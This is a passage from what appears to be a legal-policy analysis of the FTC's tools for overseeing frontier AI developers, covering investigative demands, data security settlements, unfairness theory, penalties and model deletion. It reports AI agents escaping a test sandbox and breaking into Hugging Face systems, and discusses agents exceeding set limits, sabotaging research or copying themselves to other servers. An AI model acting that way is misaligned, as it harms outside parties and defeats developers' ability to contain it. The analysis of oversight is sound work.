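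The negotiation can last most of a year. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, received a demand in May 2025. By January 2026, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), NewsGuard said it had handed over more than 41,000 pages and held at least ten working sessions with FTC staff, who still wanted more.

Section 20 also makes the demand the FTC's only compulsory tool for investigating unfair or deceptive practices. The agency therefore cannot build such a case by sending 6(b) orders, and the two powers differ in several ways that matter to a tracker:

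| | 6(b) order | Civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To understand a company or an industry | To find out whether someone has broken the law |
| What the recipient supplies | A written report, under oath if the FTC requires it | Documents, objects, written answers, testimony or a mixture |
| Secrecy | The FTC announced both AI studies and named the recipients | The investigation is usually non-public |
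| Use in litigation | The FTC does not collect the answers for a case, though they may prompt an investigation | The FTC collects the material as possible evidence for a complaint or trial |
| Cost of refusing | A small daily fine after a notice of default, and possibly a court order | Nothing until a court orders compliance |

An FTC employee who leaks the answers to a demand commits a crime, and the FTC can share those answers with other agencies only under much the same restrictions that apply to 6(b) reports.

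### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

The FTC had investigated OpenAI before. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page demand in which the agency said it was investigating whether OpenAI had been unfair or deceptive in its handling of privacy and data security, and whether its products had harmed consumers, including by damaging their reputations. ChatGPT sometimes made up accusations about real people.

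The questions went well beyond those two subjects. The FTC asked OpenAI:

- where it had obtained the data for training its models, and how
- how it used human feedback to refine a model
- how it tested its models and assessed their risks before releasing a new one
- what it did about false statements concerning real people
- what had happened in March 2023, when a software bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details

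The FTC was already questioning a frontier developer about training, testing and release three months before Executive Order 14110 and four months before its own AI resolution. The resolution let the agency issue such demands faster but gave it no new power.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the request had begun with a leak but said the company would cooperate. Two years later the FTC had announced neither a complaint nor a settlement. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to review investigations begun under President Biden to make sure they did not overburden AI innovation. OpenAI's answers may have satisfied the staff, or a new administration may have lost interest. Outsiders cannot tell, and they know what the FTC asked only because someone leaked the demand.

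### From the summer incidents to the testimony demands

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for running risky software. They had then broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Other disclosures followed. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents. Many of these may turn out to be harmless.

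Capelouto and Gold and Walker both reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior FTC official told Reuters that Ferguson was already concerned about the companies and that the breach made the matter more urgent. The original reason for his concern is less clear.

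At a Reuters event on September 25, Ferguson said existing consumer protection and product liability law should come first, and that Congress should consider new powers only if those laws proved inadequate. He also objected to talking about AI agents as if they were people, because he thought it helped companies avoid blame for results they had caused. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan called this the clearest message yet from an administration official on liability for autonomous agents.

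The analogy works best where the agent did what its developer asked. If a company tells an agent to find and attack weak points and it attacks a stranger's website, the company gave the instruction and chose the test conditions. Ferguson could make this argument without abandoning his 2024 dissent in the Rytr case, which objected to holding a developer responsible for what its customers might do with a writing tool. The analogy is less helpful when an agent exceeds its limits and does something nobody told it to do. The FTC would then have to argue that the company failed to contain the agent properly.

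Section 5 has an advantage over hacking law here because the FTC does not need to prove intent for either an unfair or a deceptive practice. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking statutes fit autonomous agents badly. The main federal statute requires a person to access a computer "intentionally", and a developer whose agent left its sandbox can plausibly deny intent.

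The New York Post first reported the investigation on September 30. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to Axios that day that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks. A senior official told Reuters that the investigation was industry-wide and that the FTC planned to demand information and executives' testimony. The day before the news broke, the companies had agreed to voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House.

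The FTC sent document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Its spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed both companies about potential consumer protection violations, but declined to say more. The details come from one unnamed source in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), who said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said that the FTC would later send demands to outside AI organizations. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "engage constructively" and reports finding no statement from Anthropic.

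On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson confirmed this and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC has officially confirmed the investigation, the two document demands and the demands for testimony. The only account of what it wants to know about the companies' models is anonymous. That account is plausible because it matches the public statements and the FTC's past practice, but any argument about the content of the demands has to be somewhat tentative.

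### What the FTC could learn about unreleased models

Curi reported that several of the incidents involved models the companies had not released. If the FTC asks for documents about those incidents, it will learn about systems that no customer has used. A complete file on one breakout would probably cover:

- which model the company was testing, and how far along it was
- what staff told the agent to do, and what access they gave it
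- a log of what the agent did
- when the company noticed, and what it changed afterwards

In the chatbot study, the FTC asked companies for written accounts of how they tested their products. Logs are better evidence, because it is harder for a company's lawyers to make a record of an agent attacking a website look reassuring than to write a reassuring description of a testing program.

The FTC can also use testimony to learn why a company made a decision. Walker notes that in late September OpenAI called off the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in safety tests. The FTC could ask for the test results and related emails, then question an executive under oath about whether anyone wanted to release the model anyway, and who. A licensing agency would ask much the same questions, but before every release.

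The FTC's power to demand information has several gaps. The relevance test is lenient but still requires some connection to the investigation, and the FTC would struggle to find one for a training run that led to no incident and involved no consumers. The companies can withhold legally privileged material, which may include parts of an internal inquiry run by their lawyers. The FTC also cannot obtain logs that the companies never kept.

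Ferguson said at the Reuters event that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan reads this as the start of a "de facto federal standard" under which companies must keep permanent records of every instruction to an agent. That reading seems too strong. A conference remark is not legally binding, and to punish a company for poor records, the FTC would have to prove that the missing records were themselves unfair or that they made some claim deceptive. Companies may well keep better logs anyway, if only to defend themselves.

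A demand also covers past events. WPATH's covered January 2021 to the day it finished complying, and the recipient of a demand like that has no duty to report what happens afterward. The FTC would need to send another demand to learn of a new model. It could keep sending them while the investigation stayed open, which might be years, and this would come fairly close to tracking the two companies. But the agency would have to keep suspecting a violation, and it would be tracking only the companies it suspected.

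### Why METR can get a demand

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is an attractive witness because it has worked with several developers. Its files could let the FTC compare a company's account of a model with an outside tester's. The partnership study allowed the same kind of check between AI developers and their cloud providers.

As a nonprofit, METR probably can't be sued under Section 5, but the FTC can still demand information from it. Section 20 lets the FTC send a demand to any "person", which it defines to include individuals, corporations, associations and any "other legal entity". WPATH argued that the FTC couldn't send such a demand to a nonprofit. Ferguson replied that WPATH had confused the power to investigate with the power to sue, and he cited FTC decisions from 2010, 2014 and 2023 that took the same view.

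He added that the FTC need not accept an organization's claim to be a nonprofit. The agency can demand its financial statements and check whether it really operates for somebody's profit. In June 2026 the FTC and several Republican-led states sued WPATH in a Texas federal court, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. World Professional Association for Transgender Health* (2026). WPATH has professional members who might profit from its work, so the FTC has some basis for arguing that it operates for their profit. The FTC would have less basis for such an argument against a research group such as METR. A suit against METR therefore looks unlikely, but the WPATH case suggests it is not impossible.

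METR's role in the investigation is uncertain. Capelouto and Gold describe it as a subject, while the official who spoke to Reuters named it only among the organizations that would have to supply information. Developers let METR test their models voluntarily, and either way, some may share less if they expect its notes to reach government lawyers. If outside testing largely stopped as a result, the government would know less about frontier models in the long run.

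### The injury the FTC would have to prove

If the FTC sues, deception is probably the easier case to make. The reported request for marketing materials and privacy policies suggests that staff are at least considering such a case. If a company told customers that its agents stay within the limits it sets, but its own logs recorded them repeatedly exceeding those limits, the FTC could compare the claim with the logs and would not have to find anyone whom an agent had harmed.

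An unfairness case needs an actual or likely injury to consumers. The Hugging Face breach is an awkward example because the most obvious victim is Hugging Face itself, a business that presumably had to spend money on repairs. The FTC would do better to look for people who used the platform and lost private data or access to their accounts. They need not be OpenAI's customers, and the injury to each person can be small if enough people suffer it. But if the agents touched only internal systems and did no lasting harm, the FTC would have to argue that injury is likely because a company with many such incidents will eventually hurt somebody.

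The rest of the unfairness test is easier to meet. Hugging Face users could not have known that OpenAI was running a hacking test, let alone avoided it. On benefits, OpenAI would argue, correctly, that it has to test whether a model can hack before releasing it. The FTC could agree and challenge only the weak sandbox. It would then have to show that the harm stronger isolation would have prevented outweighs the added delay or expense in testing.

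A public interest law group made a broader argument when it sued OpenAI over the breach on September 29. It alleged an unfair business practice that "threatens serious harm on the public" (quoted in Walker). The FTC cannot rely on harm to the public alone, because its unfairness test requires injury to consumers.

The FTC could also close the investigation without suing, as it often does. Even then, the companies would have spent months answering questions, and that burden is the main objection to demands.

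### Can the FTC use demands to punish companies it dislikes?

In October 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its S-1, the registration document that US law requires before such a sale, the company warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. It also said that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. The testimony demands went out on the day Anthropic began pitching the shares to investors. Curi writes that the administration's focus on Anthropic "appears to confirm" the warning about scrutiny.

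The public evidence for that is thin. OpenAI and Anthropic received document demands of about the same length on the same day, and people at other companies received testimony demands too. It is odd that the FTC was willing to name only Anthropic. But a company preparing a share sale has a legal incentive to list every risk it can, so the S-1 is weak evidence of what officials intended.

The FTC's recent record makes the worry more reasonable. In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog group, reported that advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social network, appeared next to antisemitic posts. In May 2025, as part of an investigation into advertising boycotts, the FTC sent the group a 16-page demand for twenty categories of material, including its budgets, its methods for evaluating news sources and its communications with similar organizations. Media Matters sued, arguing that the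 FTC was retaliating against it for its reporting, and in August a federal judge blocked the demand.

The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that ruling during its appeal, but two of three judges refused in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). Under a 1927 Supreme Court case, a company that objects to a demand normally has to wait for the FTC to go to court. The two judges thought Media Matters could probably sue at once because the demand was already harming its speech. Other groups had stopped communicating with it, and it had held back from some reporting on the FTC.

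To win a retaliation claim, the recipient of a demand has to show that:

1. it said or did something that the First Amendment protects
2. the agency responded in a way that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again
3. the speech caused the agency's response

At that stage the FTC disputed only the third point, and the facts weighed against it. Ferguson had called for investigations of advertiser boycotts shortly before he became chairman, and had complained about "progressives" who were "fighting disinformation". He then hired senior staff who had publicly insulted Media Matters, in one case calling it "scum of the earth". The demand also left out the legally required statement of the suspected violation. The judges nevertheless stressed how unusual the case was and said that Media Matters would face "daunting legal hurdles" before a final win.

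In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter, and the two sides ended the litigation on May 4. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand and stated in writing that the group was not a target of any investigation. Media Matters calls this a "complete and total victory", and for the group it was close to one. But other companies can cite only a preliminary ruling, because the appeals court never decided the case.

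Ferguson had meanwhile written the FTC's fullest answer to the objection when he rejected WPATH's petition. He doubted that the Constitution gives anyone a claim against a retaliatory investigation, and noted that several appeals courts share that doubt. He argued that even if such a claim exists, courts presume that officials act properly, so the recipient of a demand must prove that the FTC would not have sent it without a retaliatory motive. He said the recipient faces no threat of a penalty until a court has heard its objections and ordered it to comply. He treated Media Matters as limited to its particular facts.

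The point about penalties is the weakest part of this answer, because the D.C. Circuit had already accepted evidence that a pending demand can do harm before any court enforces it. In April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously recognized in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* that subpoenas can cause First Amendment harm, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supported Media Matters' right to sue early. About a week later, Judge James Boasberg temporarily blocked the FTC's demands to WPATH and the Endocrine Society, another medical group. He found that each group was likely to prove retaliation, as Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026) reports.

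The FTC got around Judge Boasberg by suing WPATH in Texas on June 17. Soon afterwards it withdrew its demands to WPATH, the Endocrine Society and the American Academy of Pediatrics, telling the courts that it no longer needed them. *DDC won't protect World Professional Association for Transgender Health against FTC/WD Tex* (2026) reports that Boasberg declined in July to shield WPATH from the Texas suit. A retaliation claim can therefore block the FTC's demands for information without preventing it from suing.

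Anthropic or OpenAI would have a harder time than these groups. Both companies speak publicly about AI policy, which the First Amendment protects. Ferguson has accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would protect them from smaller competitors, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubts they are sincere in asking for safety regulation. A lawyer for either company would certainly quote those remarks. But the FTC has an ordinary reason to investigate, since the companies' agents hacked other people's systems. The companies would find it difficult to prove that the FTC would not have investigated them if they had kept quiet about policy.

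The risk of retaliation claims is still a reason for a tracker to prefer 6(b) orders. If the FTC put the same questions to every developer above a fixed computing threshold, none could easily argue that it had been singled out for its opinions. With demands, officials decide which companies to suspect, and a company that thinks they chose it for political reasons may go to court before it hands over any logs.

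## Data security settlements as a model for AI safety duties

The FTC can demand documents to learn what a developer has already done, but it has to win a case or negotiate a settlement to change what the developer does next. It has been doing this to technology companies longest in data security, and Bullock and colleagues suggested in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that the same approach could make AI developers follow good safety practice.

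### How the FTC created a duty without a statute

Congress has passed data security laws for particular fields, such as health care and banking, but no general one. The FTC has used Section 5 to fill the gap since 2002, according to its *Commission Statement Marking the FTC's 50th Data Security Settlement* (2014). It began with deception claims, and that year it settled with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had promised privacy to people who signed up for email reminders about Prozac, then sent a message that showed every subscriber's address to all the others.

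A company that had made no promises about security could not be accused of breaking them. In 2005 the FTC accused BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores, of protecting customers' card details so badly that the practice was unfair, regardless of what the company had promised. This extended the FTC's enforcement beyond broken promises to something close to a general duty of reasonable security.

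Most cases since then have followed the same course. The FTC learns of a breach, often from the press or the company itself, and drafts a complaint that lists the safeguards the company lacked. The company settles, and the FTC publishes the complaint and the order. Lawyers for other companies read the list and tell their clients to fix the same weaknesses. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that businesses had come to treat these settlements much like case law, although judges had ruled on very few. The Atlantic Council's DFRLab (2024) studied 47 cases and concluded that the FTC had "effectively constructed a body of 'reasonable' cybersecurity practices".

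In a January 2026 report to Congress, the FTC (2026) counted more than 90 data security actions. The agency judges whether security is reasonable by the amount and sensitivity of the data, the size and complexity of the business, and the cost of the available tools. It does not expect perfection, and a breach alone does not prove a violation.

The FTC's 2016 order against LabMD, a laboratory that tested patients for cancer, contains the terms that the agency used for many years. LabMD had to:

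- write down and maintain a security program, with a named employee in charge
- identify risks inside and outside the company, put safeguards in place and test them regularly
- hire an independent professional to assess the program after 180 days and then every two years for twenty years
- give the FTC thirty days' notice of a sale, merger or similar change that might affect its compliance

These terms give the government less information than one might expect. LabMD had to send the FTC only its first assessment and could keep later ones on file unless the agency asked for them. A regulator that wanted to track AI development through such orders would need to change that default.

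Recent orders expire sooner but are in some ways stricter. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, reports that two settlements announced in December 2025 last ten years instead of twenty and require a senior officer at each company to certify compliance to the FTC every year. One of the companies, Illuminate Education, sells software to schools and had lost the data of about 10 million students. Its final order, which the FTC approved 2–0 in June 2026, also requires it to tell the agency whenever it reports a breach of personal information to another government body. The FTC has therefore continued to enforce data security after the change of administration, even though its current leadership wants to read Section 5 narrowly.

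### Wyndham: a court accepts the theory

Wyndham Worldwide, a hotel company, was one of the few defendants that fought the FTC instead of settling. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015), the FTC alleged that the hackers compromised more than 619,000 payment cards and made $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC sued in 2012, alleging that Wyndham had, among other failures, stored card numbers as readable text, used easily guessed passwords and failed to watch for malware that had already been used against it.

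Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case. Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015) sets out the company's main arguments. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected all of them in August 2015.

Wyndham argued that Congress would not have passed data security laws for particular industries if Section 5 already covered the subject. The court saw no conflict between those laws and Section 5. An AI developer that cited the many AI bills in Congress as evidence that the FTC lacks power could expect the same answer, since bills that have not passed are even weaker evidence than enacted laws.

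Wyndham also argued that "unfair" implies unscrupulous behavior and could not describe a business that criminals had attacked. The court replied that a company can be responsible for harm it should have foreseen, even when someone else caused it more directly. Wyndham warned that the FTC's theory would let the agency sue supermarkets for failing to sweep up banana peels. The judges answered that a supermarket that left out enough peels for 619,000 customers to fall should hardly be immune. The court's point about foreseeable harm is the most useful part of the ruling for AI safety because many of the feared harms involve a criminal who steals or misuses a model.

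Finally, Wyndham argued that it had not been told which security measures the law required. The court said the company needed only fair notice that its conduct could fail the statute's cost-benefit test. The FTC had published a security guide for businesses and complaints against other companies, and Wyndham had already suffered three breaches. An AI developer with no previous incidents could make a stronger fair notice argument, since experts agree less about how to make a model safe than about whether to encrypt card numbers, but a developer that broke its own published safety procedures would have trouble making that argument.

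The FTC's court victory over Wyndham had limits. Next TV's *Court Upholds FTC Authority Over Hack* quotes a statement from Wyndham pointing out that the court had to accept the agency's allegations as true at that stage. The company settled a few months later, so no judge decided whether its security was unfair. JD Supra notes that the court also refused to treat the FTC's settlements with other companies as binding standards. Even if Anthropic agreed to a safety test in a settlement, the FTC would still have to prove that OpenAI was unfair to skip it.

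### LabMD: a court strikes down the order

LabMD's billing manager installed LimeWire, a music-sharing program, on a work computer. She accidentally shared a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 9,300 patients. In 2008 a security company found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. When LabMD refused, the security company arranged for the FTC to get the file.

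The FTC issued its complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative law judge dismissed it because the agency had not shown that anyone had suffered or was likely to suffer substantial injury. The Commission reversed the dismissal in 2016 and issued the order described above. LabMD, by then out of business, appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

Writing for the court in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that careless data security could be unfair, but struck down the order because it required LabMD to maintain a "reasonably designed" security program without defining what that meant. He imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD had not adopted some measure, "x". An expert for the FTC would testify that any reasonable program needs x, an equally qualified expert for LabMD would disagree,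 and the order would give the judge no basis for deciding between them. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC might return to ask for y, and the court would eventually be running the company.

An order to "maintain a reasonable AI safety program" would have the same defect, and the experts would probably disagree more. The FTC could instead require a developer to run named tests before each release, keep an agent's logs for two years and cut off internet access during hacking tests. A judge could tell whether the developer had done those things, but specific duties go out of date. A test that was demanding when the parties signed the order might be trivial for the developer's next model, and the order could last another nine years.

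The FTC responded to LabMD by writing more detailed orders. Andrew Smith, who then ran its consumer protection bureau, cited the ruling when he described the change in January 2020. The Illuminate order, for example, requires multi-factor authentication, regular reviews of who has access, and an inventory of data. It still includes the general duty to run a security program, but these specific duties would be easier to enforce.

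LabMD binds courts in only three states, but a large AI developer could still use it. The FTC Act lets a company appeal a Commission order in any circuit where it does business, and every frontier developer has customers in Florida, one of the three. The FTC could sue in a federal district court elsewhere, but Judge Tjoflat noted that the federal rules require court injunctions to be specific too.

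### Facebook's review before launch

The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook came closer than any other consent order to requiring advance approval. Facebook had accepted an earlier order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of misleading users about who could see their information. The agency reopened its investigation in 2018, when it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users. The FTC accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in 2020 and lasts twenty years.

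Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. If the risk is material, as with an entirely new product or one for children, Facebook must write a statement describing the data involved, the risks and the safeguards. The statement must also explain why Facebook rejected any other known safeguard.

Facebook's own staff carry out these reviews. Its compliance officers report on them every quarter to the chief executive and an outside assessor, and must give the FTC the report on request. A committee of independent directors approves the officers' appointment, and only that committee can remove them. The assessor tests the whole privacy program every two years. The chief executive must certify compliance each quarter and risks personal penalties for a false certification.

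Under the order, the FTC can reject Facebook's choice of assessor or remove one later, but it cannot reject a product. Facebook must have safeguards against the risks its reviews identify, but it chooses those safeguards, and the FTC has to go to court if it thinks they are too weak. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, complained that it let Facebook decide what to do with people's data as long as it kept a paper trail.

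Chopra had a point, and the 2012 order suggests that outside assessors do not solve the problem. Facebook's assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, found the company's privacy controls effective for the two years ending in February 2017, even though Facebook had learned about Cambridge Analytica in December 2015. The newer order requires the assessor to gather and test evidence itself rather than rely mainly on what managers say. That should help, though Facebook still pays the assessor.

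In May 2023 the FTC proposed to go further by barring Meta (formerly Facebook) from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy program fully complied with the order. This would have been much closer to licensing, although a private assessor would have held the veto and judged the program rather than each product. Meta challenged the proceeding in court, and the Commission had not adopted the change when Lina Khan left as chair in January 2025.

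An AI version of the FTC's order against Facebook would be fairly easy to draft. Before releasing a model, the developer would record the model's dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it had adopted and those it had rejected, and the FTC could request the record. This would let the FTC track one company well. But Facebook accepted its terms because it had already broken an earlier order and faced a very large penalty. A developer facing its first complaint would have less reason to agree.

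### Applying the unfairness test to AI

The FTC would have to tie its theory to a particular act by the developer. How hard this is depends on whether the agency challenges how the developer trains, internally uses or releases a model. In all three cases, the people at risk usually can't protect themselves, so the arguments would mostly be about injury, likelihood and causation.

#### Training

Training a model does not by itself injure a consumer. The FTC could bring a familiar case if the developer trained on data it had obtained deceptively, and it has made companies delete models trained on such data. A case about dangerous capabilities would need a longer chain of events between training and injury. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a training run produces a model capable of serious cybercrime, a 20% chance that weak security then lets someone steal it, and a 10% chance that the thief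 uses it against consumers. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%.

If an attack would hurt a million people, a 1% risk of it means 10,000 expected victims, slightly more than the number of patients in LabMD's file. But Section 5(n) requires an injury that has happened or is "likely", and the FTC and the Eleventh Circuit have disagreed about what "likely" means. In its 2016 LabMD decision, the Commission said that a practice could be unfair even at a low likelihood if the possible injury was large. The court suspended the Commission's order that November and said it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. Its 2018 ruling left the question open.

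Under the court's reading, the FTC could almost never challenge a training run over harm the model might later cause. The Commission's reading might allow such a challenge, but the FTC would still need evidence to estimate how likely each harm is. The best evidence would usually be the developer's own tests, so a careful developer would create more material for a case against itself than one that barely tested.

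#### Internal use

The FTC has a better case once a developer starts using a model, even if customers cannot. An agent with access to the internet or to customers' data can hurt people outside the company, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Causation is easier to prove here because the developer's logs may record exactly what the agent did, and because the company's own agent, rather than a criminal, causes the harm.

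Many of safety researchers' concerns about internal use would still fall outside the test. An agent that sabotages its developer's research or copies itself to another of the company's servers has not yet injured a consumer. The FTC could argue that such behavior makes a later injury likely, but, as in a training case, it would have trouble if the probability of injury was low. The unfairness theory would therefore apply to internal use mainly when the agent affected someone outside the company.

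#### Release

The FTC's recent case against Illusory Systems, which runs a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks, closely parallels releasing an AI model without enough testing. According to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Announces Settlement With Crypto Firm Over Exploited Security Vulnerability* (2026), the company released inadequately tested code in June 2022. Hackers exploited a flaw in the code that August and stole about $186 million. The FTC alleged that the company's development practices were unfair and that it had misrepresented them. For systems that can take irreversible actions, such as unrecoverable transfers of money, the settlement requires Illusory to have a way to pause or limit the system quickly "if it exhibits unexpected behavior".

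That duty would need little rewriting to cover an AI agent that can spend a customer's money or delete files. If the developer skipped an ordinary test and the agent emptied thousands of bank accounts, the FTC would have a strong case. The case would be stronger if the developer had also ignored a warning. In its complaint against Illuminate, the FTC alleged that a vendor had told the company about numerous weaknesses almost two years before the breach.

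The FTC's case is harder to make when a user causes the harm. Wyndham helps the agency because it covers foreseeable crimes by other people, but the FTC would also have to show that the missing safeguard made a difference. A scammer who used one company's model to write convincing messages could perhaps have used a competitor's, or a model that anyone can download. The Illusory case involved one flaw, one theft and a measurable loss, while the evidence in a chatbot fraud case would usually be much less clear.

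#### Why weapons fit badly

An AI model that helped someone build a biological weapon could cause far worse injury than any data breach, and the victims could not avoid it. The FTC has some precedent for giving weight to severity. In *International Harvester* (1984), it found that a tractor maker had acted unfairly by not properly warning farmers that hot fuel could spurt from the tank, although serious accidents were very rare. But the agency could examine accidents that had already happened. For a biological attack, it would have to prove the likelihood of an event that may never have occurred, and show that the model would increase that likelihood.

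Some of the best evidence might be classified or too dangerous to discuss at an ordinary trial. The FTC would need outside experts on pathogens to explain the evidence, and the developer would hire its own. Even if the agency challenged only a missing safeguard, such as a filter for questions about pathogens, it would have to show how much the filter would have reduced the risk. A lawsuit after a successful attack would come too late to prevent the harm.

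### A stopgap license and the case against it

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* bases its case for a stopgap on the FTC's record in data security cases. The vast majority of those cases ended in settlements with required practices and outside audits, so the FTC might be able to impose safety duties on AI developers without a final court ruling on its legal theory.

This approach could work better for AI than for data security because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Millions of businesses hold personal data, and the FTC has settled with fewer than 100 of them in over twenty years. Five or six consent orders could cover most frontier AI development, so the FTC would not need to depend on other companies imitating those under order.

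On the other hand, those companies can afford to fight. The agency's data security defendants included many small firms for which a trial could cost more than compliance. A frontier developer might spend several years in court to avoid ten years of safety reviews, and it could cite LabMD against any broad order. The FTC also started its data security campaign when the industry already had widely accepted protections, such as encryption and firewalls, and it mostly punished companies for ignoring them. For AI, it would have to decide which safety practices to treat as accepted while researchers are still arguing about them.

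Melissa Holyoak, then a Republican commissioner, made a more basic objection two months after the memo appeared. Her speech, *A Path Forward on Privacy, Advertising, and AI* (Holyoak, 2024), did not discuss the memo but addressed calls for the FTC to write "guardrails" for AI. She said that acting without rigorous evidence was likely to reduce innovation and harm consumers, and that regulation can protect large companies, which can afford to comply, from smaller competitors. She said that "the Commission is not Congress", but that she would enforce AI rules if Congress gave the agency that job.

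Holyoak's objection is strongest against a plan to regulate a whole industry through settlements. She had accused the Commission of "backdoor rulemaking" for using old cases to threaten penalties against companies whose conduct was quite different. A series of nearly identical AI settlements would invite the same complaint, because the FTC would be setting industry policy without the evidence and public hearings that a formal rule requires. The objection would be weaker against a single case in which a developer's carelessness had plainly hurt people. She supported targeted enforcement and more 6(b) studies of AI.

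The FTC had become a divisive agency by 2024, and Bullock and colleagues themselves worried in the memo that an aggressive AI campaign could make safety a partisan issue and hurt the chances of legislation. Holyoak similarly warned that Congress might refuse to give new powers to an agency that stretched its existing ones. A stopgap would not be worthwhile if it made a permanent law harder to pass, though it is hard to predict how Congress would react.

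### What a violation costs

A developer might also refuse to settle because a first violation of Section 5 usually carries no civil penalty. Verkada, a security camera company, paid $2.95 million in its 2024 data security settlement, but the penalty was for breaking a law on marketing emails. The FTC could not seek a comparable penalty for the security failures that let a hacker watch patients in psychiatric hospitals.

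For decades the FTC made up for this by asking federal courts to order refunds under Section 13(b). In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed a $1.27 billion award the agency had won from a payday lender that misled borrowers about the cost of their loans. The Court held that Section 13(b), which mentions only injunctions, does not authorize courts to order refunds. Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) notes that the agency under President Biden then signaled that it would rely more on other remedies, including model deletion.

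The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower route, Section 19 of the FTC Act. Unless the company broke a rule, the agency must first win a final order in its own administrative process. It must then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Lying about safety tests might meet that standard, but careless testing by an honest developer probably would not, so the victims could get nothing through the FTC unless the developer agreed to pay in a settlement. Illusory did agree to return any stolen money it had recovered.

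Once a company is under an order, the sums can become much larger. The FTC set the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation in January 2025, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. Suppose a consent order requires a developer to complete a safety review before releasing any model. The developer releases one without the review and takes 120 days to finish it:

120 days × $53,088 = $6,370,560

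That is less than 1% of Amodei's 2024 figure of about $1 billion for training a frontier model. A developer in a close race might decide that a four-month lead is worth the money.

The FTC could instead ask the court to count each customer who received the unreviewed model as a separate violation. With 100,000 customers, the maximum would rise to about $5.3 billion. There is some precedent for this. In 1981 the Third Circuit agreed that each of nearly 18 million Reader's Digest sweepstakes mailings was a separate violation of a consent order. Yet the court upheld a penalty of only $1.75 million, or about ten cents per letter, because judges have wide discretion below the maximum. Facebook's $5 billion settlement shows that the FTC can negotiate a very large sum when the possible violations run into the millions.

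The court can also issue an injunction to enforce the order if the violation is likely to continue. In the example, the FTC could ask a judge to make the developer withdraw the model until it finished the review. For a company that earns more each day than the daily penalty, withdrawal would be the more serious threat. Such an injunction is the closest a consent order comes to revoking a license, but the FTC would have to persuade a judge first, and the model would already have been released.

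## Orders to delete or stop using AI models

Since 2019 the FTC has ordered companies to destroy AI models, and it banned one retailer from using face recognition for five years. The FTC doesn't license AI models, but these orders can make a company stop using one, as a licensing agency could by revoking a license. Lawyers often call an order to destroy a model "algorithmic disgorgement", after an older remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over their profits. "Model deletion" is a better name because the company destroys the model instead of handing it over.

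### How the remedy began

The FTC's first model deletion order was against Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy at the center of Facebook's 2018 privacy scandal. The FTC alleged that the company collected Facebook users' personal information after falsely claiming to take nothing that could identify them, then used it to train algorithms for targeting political and commercial advertisements (Wilf-Townsend 2025, *The Deletion Remedy*). In November 2019 the FTC ordered the company to destroy the information and any algorithm or other work derived even partly from it. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt and did not contest the case, so the order had little effect on it.

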